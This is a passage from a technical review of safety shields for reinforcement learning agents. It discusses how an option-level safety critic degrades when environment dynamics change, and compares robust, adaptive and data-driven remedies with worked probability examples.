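The threshold works better than reweighting when the scores are correct, but with the old scores it rejects the option that is now safer and forces the agent to take the one that has deteriorated. Reweighting does less harm in that case because the scores only partly determine the agent's choice. A designer who adds a threshold to POS therefore has more reason to keep the critic up to date.

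Ascari and colleagues do not test POS under such a change. School time alters the scene, but the agent observes whether it is school time and trains in both conditions. The probability of inertia stays at 0.3 throughout. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more suitable test for single actions. The agent trains in a gridworld with a clear route, then has to cross the same grid with obstacles on that route. A comparable test of POS would freeze a pretrained critic, move the pedestrians to another street or raise the probability of inertia to 0.6, and count violations before any further learning.

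If the pedestrians moved, the critic would probably fail, because neither the coordinates nor the school-time signal would show where they had gone. The sensors would detect them one cell ahead, but POS uses these readings to train the critic, not to interrupt an option. Adding a PLS check inside each option would let the agent stop in front of a pedestrian the critic had missed. None of the shields discussed here, including POS, combines the two levels this way.

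### Updating the critic after a change

If the critic keeps learning, its score for the ten-step option should eventually fall to 0.60, but slowly, because each update accounts for the change in only one step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Ascari and colleagues use at the start of pretraining their tabular critic, the score takes about 30 runs on average to drop below 0.80, and about 12 of those runs would include a violation. If the agent moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome of each complete run, four runs would be enough on average. This calculation assumes one update per visited state. A critic that learns repeatedly from stored experience could be faster if most of that experience comes from after the change.

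Updating also requires per-step safety ratings that reflect the change. The rules in LogiCity treat an action as moving the agent to the neighbouring cell in that direction. On a slippery walkway with a drop on either side, such rules would rate a step forward as completely safe because the next cell is solid floor. The critic would keep giving the walkway a score of 1, however often the agent slipped off. To learn about slips, the agent needs a signal based on where it actually ended up.

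The rules could also let the critic learn about a danger without a collision. If the sensors show that the next move is unsafe, the target is 0 regardless of what follows, so the agent could approach a pedestrian, record a target of 0 and stop. This follows from the update formula but is untested.

#### Exploring what the shield blocks

An option that becomes safer after a change poses the opposite problem, because a rejected option never runs and so keeps its low score. Brorholt and colleagues had this problem with single actions in an environment that did not change. Their shield could not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions it had little data about, so it blocked both. To get around this, they let the agent pick a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would have blocked it. Without these random actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks.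 But a random action can be unsafe, and a random option would be riskier because it would commit the agent for many steps.

Old data can also delay learning. Two of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues tested give every recorded transition the same weight, which is appropriate in an environment that never changes. Suppose such an estimator has recorded 1,000 steps that were 99% safe and then 100 that were 95% safe. The combined estimate is 98.6% per step, which gives a ten-step option a score of 0.87. The option still passes a threshold of 0.85 after ten runs on the new floor, although about four of those runs will have failed. Giving recent data more weight would correct the score sooner but make it noisier when nothing has changed.

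Updating the shield more often can make the agent more or less safe, depending on the task. When Brorholt and colleagues updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, unsafe episodes rose from 4.0% to 9.7% in a task where the agent walks round a predator, but fell from 8.2% to 0.0% in the gravity task. Each update changes which actions are available, so the policy has to adapt to what is in effect a new environment.

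#### Inferring the new dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, adapt a shield without retraining any network. Before the task begins, they train a set of functions $g_1, \dots, g_k$ on many versions of the dynamics. During the task, the agent predicts the next state as

$$\hat s' = b_1\, g_1(s,a) + \dots + b_k\, g_k(s,a)$$

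and uses its recent steps to find the coefficients $b_i$ that fit best. On a slippery floor, the coefficients change and so do the predictions. When the agent gets close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts a safety margin from the predicted distance to the hazard and rejects the actions for which the result is not positive. The margin grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the highest result.

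Kwon and colleagues trained two simulated robots on four tasks, with gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the robots with values of 0.15–0.3 and 1.7–2.5 and with more obstacles. Their full method, which also penalises cost during training, combined high returns with few violations in all the tasks. The six baselines varied more or gave up return for safety, even though they received the true values of the changed parameters as input. The method increased running time by 5% to 45%. Each method had only three training runs, but the experiment directly tests a shield under changed dynamics, and POS has no such test.

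The method usually looks only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors accumulate. In theory, it keeps the average rate of violations within the chosen failure rate, which was 2%, but only if a safe action is always available and the margins remain accurate. A ten-step option with a 2% risk at each step would be safe 82% of the time.

The two approaches could complement each other. If the option-safety critic received the coefficients $b_i$ as an additional input and trained on many different floors, its scores could fall after a few unusual steps, before any violation. Neither team has tested this combination. It would help only with changes similar to those in training, and the agent would need to take a few harmless steps on the new floor before it had to choose.

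### Scores for the worst case

A designer who knows the range of possible changes can calculate the lowest score over an uncertainty set in advance. For options, the recursion would become

$$f(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(\beta_o(s')+(1-\beta_o(s'))f(s')\big)\Big]$$

This formula combines POS with the robust Bellman equation, and none of the published work cited here uses it. The argument that it has a single solution should still hold if the option ends within $N$ steps under every model in the set. If the per-step safety is uncertain, the agent also has to use the lowest possible value. In the example, steps that are between 95% and 99% safe give a score of 0.60, so the agent prefers the 80% option even before the floor changes. On a good floor, this means it chooses an option that is 80% safe over one that is 90% safe.

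Worst-case shields already exist for single actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each transition probability from samples, and their shield assumes the most harmful probabilities within these intervals. In the bridge example, if the chance of reaching the bridge may be as high as 0.2, the action needs a budget of 0.14 and the shield blocks it. They prove that every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. In tests in three environments, including a version of Pacman, these robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on single best estimates often missed it when there was little data. With very few samples, however, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

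A robust shield does not always lead to a safer policy. In the aircraft task, Brorholt and colleagues found that the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it knew well, because less familiar routes had wider intervals and therefore seemed more dangerous. An optimistic shield let the agent explore those routes.

Intervals estimated from data account for the uncertainty caused by limited data, but not for later changes in the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its intervals from a fixed set of recordings so that they contain the true probabilities with high confidence, and more recordings make them narrower. After 20,000 steps on the old floor, an ordinary 95% interval around a safety of 0.99 extends only about 0.0014 either way, so it excludes 0.95. A shield built from this interval would be no safer on the new floor than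 one built from the estimate alone. To prepare for a change, the designer has to widen the intervals based on how much the floor could change.

#### Constraints that hold under every model

Robust constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to training. The agent maximises its worst-case return while its safety constraints also have to hold under the worst dynamics in the set:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} V_0^{\pi,p} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} V_i^{\pi,p}\ge d_i \text{ for every constraint } i$$

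Here $V_0$ is the return from the task reward and $V_i$ is the return from a reward for meeting constraint $i$. The worst model for the task may differ from the worst model for a constraint. For instance, a robot may arrive late when friction is high but fall when friction is low.

The Lagrangian methods that many safe agents use are less reliable in this setting. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the duality gap, which can also affect OC3, is zero under certain conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves, using a counterexample with two states and two actions, that the gap can be positive when the dynamics are uncertain. A Lagrangian method may therefore miss the best policy that meets the constraints. The paper's alternative works on the constrained problem directly, without a penalty weight. In tests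 with a gridworld and a hill-climbing car, it met the worst-case constraints, while a similar non-robust method could violate them.

A designer could use such a method to train the high-level policy over a fixed set of options. Each model in the uncertainty set would have to describe where the options end, how long they take and how much harm they cause under one version of the dynamics. This combination is also untested. Unlike a shield, the trained policy would not check each option before running it, so the designer might still want to add a shield.

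### Limiting options to tested conditions

The third remedy is to use an option only in states and conditions where someone has tested it. This requires no model, but it requires a record of the test conditions, such as floor friction, load and layout. It also requires sensors to check whether the current conditions match. The LogiCity critic receives no input that would reveal a change in inertia, so it could not apply this rule.

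The number of tests depends on how safe the designer requires the option to be. An option that is 90% safe has less than a 5% chance of completing 29 runs without a violation, so 29 clean runs are reasonable evidence that an option is more than 90% safe. For the same evidence at 99%, the designer needs 299 clean runs. These numbers apply to one set of conditions and one distribution of starting states, so testing an option on three floors, after each of four preceding options, would require twelve such series.

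The agent can also look for signs that conditions have changed. If an option has a score of 0.90, the probability of three or more violations in five runs is only 0.9%, so an agent that sees that many should stop relying on the score. Prediction errors can reveal a change earlier, without a violation. If a robot slides three centimetres further than expected in an empty hall, it learns that the floor is different and can suspend its old scores before it reaches the stairs.
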